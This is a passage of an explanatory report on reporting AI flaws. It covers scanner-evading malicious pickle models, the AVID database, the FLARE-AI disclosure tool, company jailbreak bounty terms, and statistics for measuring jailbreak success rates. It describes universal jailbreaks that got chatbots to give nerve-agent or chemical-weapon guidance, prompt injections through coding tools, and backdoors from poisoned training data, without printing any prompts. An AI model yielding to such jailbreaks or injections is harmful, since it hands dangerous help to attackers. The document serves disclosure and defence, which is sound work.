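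These "safe" labels prove little against a capable attacker. In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) found 22 ways in which five AI frameworks load pickle-based models, and existing scanners missed 19 of them entirely. They also identified 133 functions that an attacker could misuse. Attacks built on these functions got past the best scanner 89% of the time. The researchers designed the attacks to evade detection, so 89% isn't the share of malicious uploads that Hugging Face misses.

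False alarms are a problem because malicious models are so rare. In *Models Are Codes* (2024), Zhao, Wang and colleagues searched more than 705,000 models and found 91 malicious ones, or about one in 7,700, though they may have missed some. A scanner that caught all 91 and wrongly flagged just 1% of the rest would produce about 7,000 false alarms, or 77 for every malicious model. Users who see that many false alarms will probably start to ignore the scanner's warnings.

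Safer formats avoid much of this guesswork. Safetensors, which Hugging Face developed, stores a model's numbers and their labels but no instructions to run. But *PickleBall* (Kellas, Christou and colleagues, 2025) found that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle. A company may also have downloaded a malicious file before the hub labelled it, and if the file has no CVE record, the company's vulnerability scanner won't flag the downloaded copy.

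## AVID: a database built for AI failures

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) accepts failures that the CVE system mostly leaves out, such as jailbreaks, biased answers and invented citations. It is a project of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, an American non-profit, and depends on volunteers. Its stated mission is to evaluate AI systems for specific harms and keep the results in "a single source of truth". Since a rebuild in 2026, however, most of its new records have come from other databases or from automated tests.

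### Reports and vulnerabilities

AVID keeps two kinds of record. A report documents one occurrence of a failure with supporting evidence, while a vulnerability entry describes a failure that recurs. In *Introducing AVID v0.1*, Subho Majumdar, one of AVID's six leaders, compared the vulnerability entries to CVE records and expected some reports to be more detailed and easier to reproduce. The first release contained 13 vulnerability entries and five reports.

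A vulnerability in AVID doesn't have to involve an attacker. AVID's *Database* lists 39 vulnerabilities, including attacks on malware detectors and a security robot that ended up in a fountain. Many describe a single event, such as an Uber self-driving car killing a pedestrian in Arizona. These entries fit AVID's definition of a report better than its definition of a vulnerability.

AVID's older documentation illustrates how the two kinds of record fit together using gender bias in BERT, an early language model from Google. It gives reports R0001 and R0002 of 2022 as two measurements of this bias. But in the database, R0002 is about a different model, XLM-RoBERTa, and the other BERT measurement is R0003. Anyone who followed the documentation would therefore attribute XLM-RoBERTa's result to BERT.

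AVID divides reports into four types, in order of how much quantitative evidence they contain:

| Type | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | A qualitative judgement from one sample or a handful | ChatGPT linked the wrong authors to papers (2023) |
| Advisory | A qualitative judgement from multiple incidents | The Lunary platform exposed details of team members (2026) |
| Measurement | A quantitative test with data and a metric | Kimi K2, a Chinese model, received prompts encoded in Morse code (2026) |
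| Detection | A measurement that a threshold or statistical test marks as critical | BERT showed gender bias when completing sentences (2022) |

The five reports from 2022 are the only detections. A report of a higher type isn't necessarily more reliable. AVID labels imported CVE records as advisories, even when one researcher found one flaw, and a measurement may show that a model passed its test.

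AVID originally classified every record under its own taxonomy, which has three domains: security, ethics and performance. Auditors can use the taxonomy's "effect view" to sort failures by the harm they do. Developers can use its "lifecycle view", which follows the stages of building an AI system and comes from CRISP-DM, a standard process for data-analysis projects.

This taxonomy is now one of several in AVID's *Taxonomy Library*. Users can also sort records by CVSS score or by the attack techniques in MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. An organisation can add its own categories in the format of MISP, a platform for sharing information about threats. This is sensible because security and policy teams want to sort the same failures differently, though it doesn't improve the evidence in the reports.

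### The 2026 rebuild

Majumdar announced the rebuild in *What's New in AVID*, probably in early March 2026, judging by the dates on the reports. He narrowed AVID's scope from all machine learning to general-purpose AI, including generative models, assistants such as ChatGPT, developer tools, and complete applications and agents. Older records remain as legacy entries.

The release added 277 reports but no vulnerability entries. Majumdar said this was because the field hasn't agreed on what an AI vulnerability is, and AVID wants to work with other organisations on a standard definition before it adds more. AVID's older vulnerability entries include one about a robot in a fountain, while NVIDIA opposes CVE numbers for most model behaviour. NVIDIA sees a possible exception when an attacker has poisoned a model's training data to plant a backdoor, because the altered model is a distinct file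 that people can track.

Vulnerability entries were supposed to group reports of the same recurring failure. While AVID waits for a definition before adding new ones, readers have to work out which of several dozen jailbreaks exploit the same weakness. Provisional groups that AVID could revise later might have been more useful than none.

The rebuild also added a tool that drafts a report from a web address. An AI agent reads the page and fills in AVID's fields. AVID's long form is one of at least a dozen for reporting AI flaws, and Majumdar says almost all early submitters struggled with it, so the tool removes a real obstacle. But an agent that only restructures a page doesn't verify its claims, so it would probably have turned one of July's fabricated SQLite advisories into a report of a nonexistent flaw.

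### Where the 277 reports came from

Majumdar names the sources of the new reports but doesn't give a number for each. The titles in AVID's database allow a reconstruction:

| Source | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| CVE records about AI software, from the security company Mileva's digests | 58 | 21% |
| CVE records about OpenClaw, an AI agent that people control through chat apps | 34 | 12% |
| Scans with garak, an automated testing tool | 88 | 32% |
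| Jailbreaks and prompt injections, apparently from 0DIN | 66 | 24% |
| Evaluations with Inspect, testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute | 23 | 8% |
| Other | 7 | 3% |

These add up to 276, one short of the announced total, assuming the 25 reports with 2025 numbers were part of the release. Two numbers are missing from the 2026 sequence, so a deleted report might explain the difference. One of the seven "other" reports also has a CVE number, so 93 reports, about a third of the release, repeat something already in CVE.

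The 88 garak reports all concern one model, Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. garak is an open-source program that sends a model batches of hostile prompts, called probes, and evaluates the answers. It can convert its results into AVID's format with one command, as garak's *report (AVID)* explains. AVID published a separate report for each probe. If it had published one report per model, these 88 reports would have been one, and the whole release would have had 190.

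Later releases relied on scans even more. By 23 March 2026 the list for that year had grown to 707 reports, of which 511 were garak scans of six models. Five of those models had exactly 88 reports each. They are unlikely to have all failed the same number of probes, so AVID seems to publish a report for every probe, whatever the result. The titles give the model and the probe but not whether the model failed. A model with more reports has therefore been tested more thoroughly but hasn't necessarily behaved worse.

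The jailbreak reports extend AVID's coverage more. Each is named after the trick the attacker used, such as "Haiku of Love" or "Chemical Compiler Debug". The rows don't name a source, but Majumdar credits jailbreak scans to 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI models that Mozilla launched in 2024. According to 52 of the 66 titles, the attack affects multiple models. Makers tend to keep jailbreaks out of CVE, so without AVID these attacks would probably have no public identifier.

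That March, AVID also added 26 advisories with no CVE numbers in their titles. Most describe ways to run commands or steal data through AI coding tools, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Antigravity. A company that uses these tools could find attacks in AVID that might not turn up in a search by CVE number.

The CVE imports fit the narrower scope less well. One concerns Microsoft accounts, another a Microsoft face-recognition service, and a third an industrial program for inspecting images. None of these is obviously general-purpose AI. Four other imports have titles such as "Vulnerability CVE-2024-0132", which don't describe the flaw and were apparently generated by a program when it found no title.

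Coverage also depended on which flaws the sources had selected. The release included eight flaws, all made public on 20 March 2025, in Lunary, an open-source platform for monitoring applications built on language models. It omitted at least three others from the same day, one with a severity score of 8.8. AVID later added one of the three, after its numbering for the year had passed 1,600.

### Tracing a Lunary flaw to its source

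One of the eight is AVID-2026-R0004, which Majumdar cites as an example of the consequential failures that AVID now collects. In version 1.5.5 of Lunary, a web address that returned information about an organisation's members didn't properly check who was making the request, so a user with few privileges could obtain every member's name, role or email address. The flaw didn't involve a model and could have occurred in non-AI software, such as a payroll program.

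The AVID record links to the NVD's entry for CVE-2024-10274, to a page on huntr and to the change in Lunary's code that fixed the flaw. huntr is a bug bounty platform where researchers report flaws in open-source AI software. The security company Protect AI bought it in 2023, and another security company, Palo Alto Networks, bought Protect AI in 2025. huntr pays more for flaws in AI software than it used to pay for flaws in open-source software generally.

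huntr was also the CNA. vuln.today's *Lunary CVE-2024-10274* (2025) gives a huntr email address as the record's source. The number before it belongs to another Lunary flaw, which the same code change fixed, and GCVE's *CVE-2024-10273* (2025) names huntr as the organisation that assigned that number. So huntr took in the reports, ran the bounty programme and published the records. On huntr, either the project's maintainer or one of huntr's own administrators can confirm a report, which means that a maker who never answers doesn't necessarily block it.

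AVID's page doesn't indicate which of them confirmed the Lunary flaw, or whether anyone at AVID repeated the test. The best available evidence is the code change, which anyone can read. Lunary's developers evidently agreed that something needed fixing, but the change doesn't show how serious the flaw was. Developers also fix bugs that they don't consider vulnerabilities, as curl's developers do with many bugs.

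Some information was lost in the AVID record. The description includes the affected version, but the structured list of affected products names only Lunary, so a scanner relying on it couldn't tell version 1.5.5 from a repaired one. AVID promises attribution to people who submit reports directly, but the credits field here is empty, and readers have to go to huntr to find out who discovered the flaw.

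AVID (2026) also gives a misleading "Date Reported" of 20 March 2025, which is when the CVE record became public. huntr reserved the neighbouring CVE number on 23 October 2024. If it reserved both numbers together, as seems likely, the researcher had reported this flaw by then, nearly five months before AVID's date. Someone who used AVID to study how quickly makers respond to reports would get the wrong answer.

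vuln.today has a different problem with dates. It puts the release of the patch on 28 March 2026, in the same minute that the site generated its own analysis. That is probably when its software processed the record.

AVID and vuln.today both give the flaw a severity score of 6.5, with identical answers to the CVSS questions. The two scores may not be independent, because vuln.today lists only one source for its score. Another public list of Lunary's CVE records gives the flaw 4.3, which is the result if an analyst rates the loss of confidentiality as low rather than high and keeps the other answers the same. Either rating is defensible for a leak of names, roles and email addresses. AVID's page shows only the higher score, so its readers wouldn't know that the severity is debatable.

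### Who checks an AVID record?

People can report a failure to AVID through a form or propose a record on GitHub. According to AVID's *Community* page, the team "will review and integrate" reports that arrive through the form. The page doesn't name a reviewer, give criteria for accepting a report or explain how to get a record corrected or withdrawn. It does invite comments by email on the database's structure and taxonomies.

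A person who disputes a CVE record knows which organisation has to answer and where to appeal if it refuses. AVID's page offers makers no comparable procedure for contesting records about their products. Anyone could presumably propose a correction on GitHub in the same way as a new record, and that would be quicker than some CVE disputes if a volunteer were available.

Some later records do explain why AVID included them. In AVID-2026-R1402, AVID (2026) states that a Lunary flaw "meets all four criteria" but doesn't list them. From the preceding sentences, the criteria seem to be that the problem is a security flaw, that people commonly use the affected software with AI, that the software is part of the supply chain for general-purpose AI, and that there is enough evidence. The explanations read like a language model's answers to a checklist, although AVID doesn't identify who or what wrote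 them.

The evidence test appears weak. For another Lunary flaw, AVID-2026-R1631, AVID (2026) considers the evidence sufficient because the CVE record has a description, a CVSS score and references. The July record of a fabricated SQLite flaw, CVE-2026-51302, had all three, so it would have passed the same test.

AVID's test of relevance is also broad. AVID (2026) included a flaw in CycloneDX, a library for listing the components of a piece of software. AVID concedes that the flaw "is not AI-specific" but argues that AI systems rely on such tools. Nearly every AI system also relies on an operating system, a web server and a library for transferring files. If AVID applied this reasoning consistently, it would copy much of CVE, and the AI failures that CVE omits would be harder to find.

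A human editor would probably have questioned other records too. R1402 describes a flaw in Lunary that let a user who had been removed from an organisation rename it with an old login token. The record classifies this as "Incorrect Synchronization", which means that a program mishandles simultaneous access to a shared resource. A failure to end the user's session seems a much better description. AVID probably copied the classification with the rest of the CVE data. Two OpenClaw reports, R0241 and R0243, have the same title but different CVE numbers. The two flaws may share a title, or one of the titles may be wrong.

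### When the source is wrong

AVID's tools can take a CVE number and build a record from the NVD's data. This is an efficient way to collect hundreds of genuine flaws, but it can also copy errors faster than AVID can correct them. If a CVE record describes a flaw that doesn't exist, the tools create a second false record with a new identifier and AVID's name on it. The match between the two records doesn't confirm the flaw, because nobody has tested the software a second time.

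Withdrawals are harder to copy than new records. The Lunary page has no field for marking a CVE record as disputed or rejected. If huntr withdrew CVE-2024-10274, someone at AVID would have to notice and then delete the report or rewrite its text. Open WebUI, which makes an interface for language models, had a related problem when its own CVE records were withdrawn. Its *AI Summaries of Rejected CVEs* warns that a model asked to summarise a withdrawn record will describe the flaw as though it exists. The notice of withdrawal is a single sentence late in the record, and the rest still describes a flaw. AVID's tool for drafting reports from web pages could make the same mistake.

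Other databases of AI failures leave more of this work to editors. The AI Incident Database collects accounts, mostly from the press, of harm that AI systems have caused or nearly caused. Its editors review submissions and group accounts of the same event, so ten newspaper articles about one crash count as one incident. MITRE ATLAS publishes a smaller set of case studies and labels each as a real incident or an exercise by researchers. Neither practice guarantees accuracy, since an editor who works from a newspaper article depends on the reporter. But grouping discourages readers from counting several accounts of one event as separate evidence, and readers can tell from a label such as "exercise" that no real attacker was involved.

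AVID imports from both of these databases and from CVE, so the same research can appear under several names. CVE-2019-20634 concerns Proofpoint's filter for scoring incoming email. Researchers collected the scores, trained a copy of the filter on them and used the copy to work out how to write emails that would get through. AVID's documentation calls CVE-2019-20634 the first CVE record about machine learning and uses it to demonstrate the import tool. The same attack also appears as a case study in MITRE ATLAS and as a vulnerability entry in AVID called "ProofPoint Evasion".

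## FLARE-AI: reporting one model flaw to many developers

AVID can give a jailbreak an identifier, but someone still has to report the jailbreak to the companies whose models it works on, and there are often several.

Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that gets chatbots from four companies to explain how to make a nerve agent. The Quillnet researcher could write to one maintainer, whose fix reached everyone who updated. This researcher has to notify four companies and the firms that have built products on their models, some of which she can't identify. If she tells only one company, it has little reason to warn its competitors. If she posts the prompt on social media, she warns all four, but anyone else who sees the post can use the prompt.

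FLARE-AI is an open-source tool meant to let someone who finds a flaw in an AI model write one report and send it to many developers. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that notifying a dozen organisations might otherwise take a day or more of filling in forms. The tool's developers released a demo on 1 July 2026.

People who work on this problem use "universal" in two senses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, call a jailbreak universal if it gets a model to answer many kinds of harmful request. One of the two researchers found tens to hundreds of these jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. FLARE-AI's developers use "universal" for flaws that affect many systems, which Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated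 Flaw Reporting*, more clearly call "transferable". The jailbreak result is worrying, but it doesn't show how many of the jailbreaks would transfer to another company's model.

### Telling a flaw from a mistake

A spam filter will miss some spam, so a report of one missed email is of little use to its maker, but a simple way to get any email past the filter is worth reporting. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes making this distinction for AI models by judging each report against the model card, a document in which the maker states the model's purpose and known limits. One of the paper's sample cards is for a malware detector that misses 10% of malicious files. The card already accounts for a single missed file, but a customer who can show that the detector misses half of them has found a flaw. For behaviour that the maker considers completely unacceptable,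 a single example can be enough.

Under this scheme, a reporter sends the maker inputs and the outputs the model should not have produced. The maker checks whether the examples support the claim, then whether they violate the card. If the maker rejects the report, the reporter can appeal to an independent panel, which may look at confidential data the reporter isn't allowed to see. Such a panel is more necessary for a hosted model than for a library like Quillnet, because the hosted model's maker may be the only party able to verify the flaw.

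The scheme's weakness is that makers write their own cards, so a maker that promised less would receive fewer valid reports. Cattell and colleagues allow a maker to state that its language model has no protections and that prompt injections are out of scope. They observe that Meta's card for Llama 2 was extensive, while Mistral's card for its base model was too sparse for their process. Their partial remedy is a "common use" clause, under which a flaw becomes reportable once enough people use the model for the purpose it affects, even if the card doesn't mention that purpose. They don't specify how many users are enough.

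Hundreds of participants tried the process in 2024 at DEF CON, a hacker conference. The organisers gave them a detailed model card, a platform for submitting statistical evidence and a panel to settle disputes. The trial showed that the process can work with all three in place, but a researcher who writes to a company on her own can rarely count on such a panel.

Cattell and colleagues also wanted accepted flaws to receive "Common Flaws and Exposures" numbers, modelled on CVE. *Building Trust* (2024) takes up the idea and proposes that a neutral body issue a number for a safety hazard after the reporter and the model's provider have analysed it.

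In 2021, the coordination centre CERT/CC considered what would happen if machine learning flaws received CVE numbers, in a set of slides titled *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (Software Engineering Institute, 2021). CERT/CC's own advisories, called vulnerability notes, may be an alternative. In one case from the slides, it published a note after researchers at Skylight Cyber found a way past Cylance's malware detector, though the flaw never got a CVE number. Householder and colleagues at CERT/CC wrote up the lessons of its AI cases in 2024. FLARE-AI's developers cite their report to show that coordinators have begun to handle AI flaws, but add that few AI researchers know these organisations exist.

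### Permission to test

A researcher who tries to make a chatbot misbehave may be breaking its terms of use. Longpre and Appel point to terms that prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection". A script that sends the same prompt 300 times to measure how often it works could arguably count as automatic data collection. Longpre and Appel want companies to offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action unless there is evidence that the researcher broke the company's rules for testing. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* says that, in return, researchers would have to avoid harming users, protect people's privacy and report what they find responsibly.

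Some companies already make such promises for security research, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave doubt that these clearly cover jailbreaks, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes. A promise also binds only the company that makes it, so the researcher with the nerve-agent prompt would need one from each of four companies. Even then, a prosecutor could bring charges.

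The full 2025 proposal has 34 authors from 24 organisations, including Google and Microsoft. The authors' signatures don't commit their employers to anything. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Responsible AI Regulation Supporting Independent Researchers*, the proposal also urges governments buying AI to favour systems open to third-party evaluation. That would give companies a commercial reason to allow the testing.

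The proposal's most ambitious part is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive reports, pass them to everyone affected, set the period before publication and handle requests to extend it. FLARE-AI does the first two of these tasks.

### Twelve ways to report a flaw

Before building the tool, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems from 11 organisations. Their main findings on each are below, with FLARE-AI added for comparison. A range means some questions appear only after certain answers.

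| System | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports | Route to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security form | 4 | 7 | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, content form | 6–9 | 12–15 | No | No |
| Anthropic | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes |
| Google | 8–9 | 10–12 | No | Yes |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes |
| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | No | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | No | No |
| AVID | 6 | 13–19 | No | Yes |
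| 0DIN | 9 | 10 | No | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Yes | Yes |
| AIAAIC, an incident repository | 9 | 10 | No | Yes |
| OECD framework | 7 | 29 | No | Yes |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | Yes | No |

Three of the 12 existing systems allow anonymous reports. The paper's chart shows four because it includes FLARE-AI. Nine of the 12 have a process through which a report could become public, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors.

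The FLARE-AI paper describes recurring problems with the channels for reporting AI flaws. The channels are hard to find, even for experienced researchers. Their scope is often unclear, and they classify harms in incompatible ways. Google, for example, defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three in its vulnerability programme. The forms also collect different information and omit details that engineers need. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the flaw is already public, although recipients of reports said this was critical for deciding what to handle first. Reports also rarely reach anyone beyond the organisation that first receives them.

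The fifth concerns sexual images of children. Even possessing such material is illegal in many places, so a researcher who saves an image model's output as evidence may be committing a crime. Only one of the 12 systems, the AI Incident Database, gave guidance about this.

The team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Fourteen were academics, the largest group, and nine worked for AI developers. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while people who receive reports wanted a detailed one. One small change was to rename the "Policy violations" section "Potential policy violations", because the original wording could make people filing a report feel they were admitting wrongdoing. Most of the organisations were North American or European, so researchers elsewhere may have problems that the consultation missed.

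### One report, several recipients

FLARE-AI's form first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the tool doesn't accept the report and directs the person to the appropriate authorities. The answers to the other two questions determine which of four kinds of report she is writing and which questions come next. For the nerve-agent prompt, she would answer that it hasn't yet caused harm but that someone could misuse it.

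The reporter then names the affected models and describes the flaw, and can add details such as steps to reproduce it. Only six fields are required. Contact details are optional in the final design, although the paper's technical appendix still lists a "reporter identifier" as a core required field.

The tool produces a file in JSON-LD, a structured text format that other organisations' software can read. She can download it and handle the rest herself, or choose recipients from a list where the tool has preselected the developers of the models she named. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy on its server, so there is no central collection of unfixed flaws for an attacker to steal. That default may become harder to keep, because the appendix also describes ways for organisations to search for reports and send status updates, which would presumably require some storage.

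FLARE-AI doesn't check whether a report is true. The paper's sample report, which is only there to show the format, contradicts itself twice. It describes how someone extracted part of OpenAI's ada and babbage models, but names GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected system. It also classifies the flaw as one that has already caused harm, although the person found it through testing. Software could route a real report with the same contradictions.

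Making reports easier to send also makes it easier to waste people's time. If ten AI developers each spent as long on the same false report as curl's team spent on a typical one in 2025, they would lose 15 to 120 hours in total. Security researchers told FLARE-AI's developers that reports with only slightly different prompts could flood the system, and suggested using software to recognise reports that mean the same thing. Such a filter would need careful design, because a small change in wording can get a jailbreak past a repaired model.

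When the paper came out, no one had measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes, and Longpre and colleagues leave both questions to future research. So far, they have tested prototypes with security researchers, who filed reports about flaws they had already found. The tests helped the team fix confusing terms, but couldn't show whether people who don't currently report flaws would start.

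At launch, FLARE-AI delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them, and Zhu and colleagues were still working on the other connections. The most useful connection may be the one with CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, CERT/CC's platform for coordinating disclosure. CERT/CC staff review incoming reports, look for the same weakness in other companies' products and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with those affected. They can also issue CVE numbers, but many jailbreaks wouldn't qualify for one, so a vulnerability note like the one on Cylance seems more likely. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still described the project as early-stage and dependent on AI companies choosing to engage.

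### Testing a flaw that appears only sometimes

A developer who receives the nerve-agent report has to find out how often the prompt works. Suppose the researcher sent it to one chatbot 20 times, in a new conversation each time, and got three dangerous answers. The observed success rate is 15%, but 20 attempts aren't enough to determine the true rate precisely. A common way to express the uncertainty is Wilson's 95% interval. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of attempts and *z* is 1.96, its limits are:

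(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.15 and *n* = 20, this gives a range of about 5% to 36% for the prompt's success rate.

The company then adds a filter, and the researcher tries the prompt another 20 times without success. These failures don't prove that the flaw is gone. If the prompt still worked at a rate *r*, the chance of 20 failures in a row would be (1 − *r*)<sup>20</sup>. That chance is 5% when *r* is about 14%, and it is higher for lower rates, so her result is quite compatible with any rate below 14%.

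If the filter did nothing, and the three successes could have fallen anywhere among the 40 attempts, the chance that all three would fall in the first 20 would be about 12%. That is too high for most scientists to accept the result as evidence that the filter works. To be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%, she would need about 300 attempts without a success.

Even a 1% success rate may be too high for a nerve agent. An attacker who can try repeatedly needs about 100 attempts on average at that rate, compared with about seven at 15%. The filter would slow him down and might give the company time to notice him and close his account, but he could still succeed.

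The same uncertainty affects whom to notify. If the prompt fails 20 times on a fourth company's chatbot, its success rate there could still be as high as 14%. The researcher should probably notify that company too and say how many times she tried.

These calculations assume that she chose the prompt before counting. Suppose instead that she tried 50 wordings, 20 times each, and that each wording works 5% of the time. There is a 98% chance that at least one would succeed three times or more. If she reports only that one, the company will get an exaggerated rate. She can avoid this by picking the best wording, then running it again and counting only the new runs.

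Mistakes in judging the answers matter too. If a human or automated reviewer wrongly counts 5% of harmless answers as dangerous, a model that never breaks its policy will appear to fail once in every 20 attempts. A chemist may have to check whether instructions for a nerve agent would work.

Longpre and Appel recommend that reports about a model's output include how often the bad output appears. FLARE-AI has a field for this, but it is optional, so a report based on one lucky attempt can go to a dozen companies. Sending such a report is defensible as a first warning about something very dangerous, but each recipient then has to measure the frequency itself.

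CSET's *Securing AI* argues that reports about machine-learning flaws should more often include a working exploit, because the extent of such a flaw is harder to establish without one. It also warns that many demonstrations ignore real-world conditions, such as poor lighting for a camera. Cattell and colleagues propose that the developer's systems store the reporter's examples and rerun them at intervals, since a flaw that disappears in one version of a model can return in the next. Both requirements would be normal in ordinary software, where programmers routinely keep a test for each bug they have fixed.

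### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accept

In mid-2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave looked at the leading developers' terms for reporting jailbreaks. Both have a stake in the subject, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several of these companies.

OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for jailbreaks that help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must first be accepted into a company's programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Anthropic's forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's express consent. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the companies grade submissions against unpublished criteria, so researchers can't know in advance what will count as proof.

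These agreements could also defeat the purpose of FLARE-AI. Someone who submits a prompt to one company's bounty may no longer be free to tell the other three, because the terms don't clearly allow it. To tell all four, she may have to report outside the bounty and give up the chance of a reward.

Anthropic has a much more open programme for jailbreaks that get its model Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. The programme doesn't pay, but anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure, because the US government had reportedly suspended access to the model over its cyber capabilities within days of its launch. That may be part of the reason, but security researchers, unlike weapons chemists, also have a long tradition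 of publishing their findings. Anthropic has since published a scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks, which it developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. People who report jailbreaks could use a scale like this to compare different companies' verdicts.

Google excludes jailbreaks from its vulnerability programme and directs people to the reporting tools inside its products. It argues that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Google's tools may suit a user who has seen one offensive answer, but they are a poor way to report a technique that produces hundreds. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them, they could give an answer a "thumbs-down" and label it unsafe, but they got no acknowledgement and had no way to describe the technique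 that produced it. A form for illegal content came with a warning that Google might take no action.

Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, also exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes. SpaceXAI provides an email address for reporting problems with its models. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that companies may avoid acknowledging such reports because a written record could later help someone sue them for negligence. An understaffed safety team would also explain the lack of a further reply, and his account contains no evidence that favours either explanation.

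The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an information-sharing agreement that lets members including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind warn each other privately. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement.

### How far ordinary disclosure carries over

The usual steps of coordinated disclosure look quite different when the flaw is a jailbreak of a hosted model:

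| Step | Flaw in ordinary software | Jailbreak of a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Often 90 days, by agreement | The developer usually sets its own timetable |
| Embargo | Ends with the fix or on an agreed date | Under some bounties, lasts until the developer consents to publication |
| Identifier | CVE number | Usually none, though AVID numbers some |
| Proof | An input that reliably triggers the flaw | A success rate, and a judgement that the answers broke a policy |
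| Fix | A new version that users install and can test | A new filter or retrained model on the developer's servers |
| Public record | CVE record and the maker's advisory | Often none |

Some of these differences come from the technology, but the missing deadlines and permanent secrecy are choices. In 2023, researchers led by a team at Google found that ChatGPT would reveal some of its training data when asked to repeat a word forever. They had not signed away the right to publish, so they could tell OpenAI privately and publish after the standard 90 days.

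### Should jailbreaks stay secret?

The case for secrecy is stronger for jailbreaks than for most software flaws. An attacker who reads a working jailbreak only has to paste it, whereas one who reads about Quillnet's overflow still has to build a malicious file and persuade someone to open it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to help them design explosives and plan attacks.

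Publishing an AI flaw also helps users less than publishing a software flaw. A company that learns of the Quillnet flaw can install version 2.4.1, but someone who uses a hosted chatbot has nothing to install. Firms that have built products on the model could add filters, but a coordinator can warn them privately, without publication. A prompt that no longer works on one company's model may still work on another's, or on downloaded copies of a model that the developer can't update remotely.

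But secrecy leaves governments and customers dependent on companies' own claims about how safe their models are. A company that grades reports of flaws in its own models has a reason to call a serious jailbreak minor. Strict agreements may also drive away the people they are meant to control. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that many jailbreakers prefer to publish on X, and Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

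The argument for secrecy is strongest for the prompt and the dangerous answers, and it still partly applies after the fix, because a slightly altered prompt may still work. It doesn't justify hiding that the flaw existed or stopping a researcher from warning another developer whose model has the same flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose agreements that keep prompts and harmful outputs confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a fixed period. Researchers could tell governments and other affected companies sooner. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want an independent organisation to grade reports and publish how many jailbreaks each model has had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took.

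A public record of the nerve-agent prompt could take the same approach. It could leave out the prompt but list the four chatbots, the dates, the kind of harm, and the number of successes and attempts before and after each fix. Readers could not repeat the test and would have to trust whoever ran it, so the record would be much more valuable if the test had been run by someone other than the researcher and the four companies.

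## Registries altered, broken into or mistaken: CNNVD, the NVD and npm

People who rely on a public record also have to trust the organisation that keeps it. The operators of China's national vulnerability database changed hundreds of its dates after a critical study. Intruders put malware on the NVD's web servers. npm, the main site for distributing JavaScript packages, mistakenly removed a legitimate package and labelled it malicious.

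### The dates that changed in China's database

The China National Vulnerability Database of Information Security (CNNVD) gives flaws its own numbers but also lists their CVE numbers, so outsiders can compare it with the NVD. Recorded Future, an American company that sells intelligence about hackers, did this in November 2017 for *China’s Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications*, comparing when the two databases had published 17,940 flaws disclosed over two years.

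CNNVD usually published flaws sooner than the NVD, taking an average of 13 days after disclosure compared with 33, because it collected information from across the web while the NVD waited for submissions. The analysts then looked for exceptions, meaning flaws that the NVD published within about six days and CNNVD only after more than 28. They found 268, or about 1.5% of the total.

They suspected that the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence agency, was holding these flaws back to see whether its hackers could use them. The evidence that the ministry runs the database is fairly direct, since CNNVD shares a floor, phone number and email domain with CNITSEC, an office of the ministry. What the ministry did with the flaws can only be inferred from the delays.

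One late entry was CVE-2017-0199, a flaw in Microsoft Office. Microsoft disclosed it on 11 April 2017 and the NVD listed it the next day, but CNNVD didn't list it until 7 June. In the meantime, a suspected Chinese hacking group was using the flaw against analysts at Russian and Central Asian financial firms.

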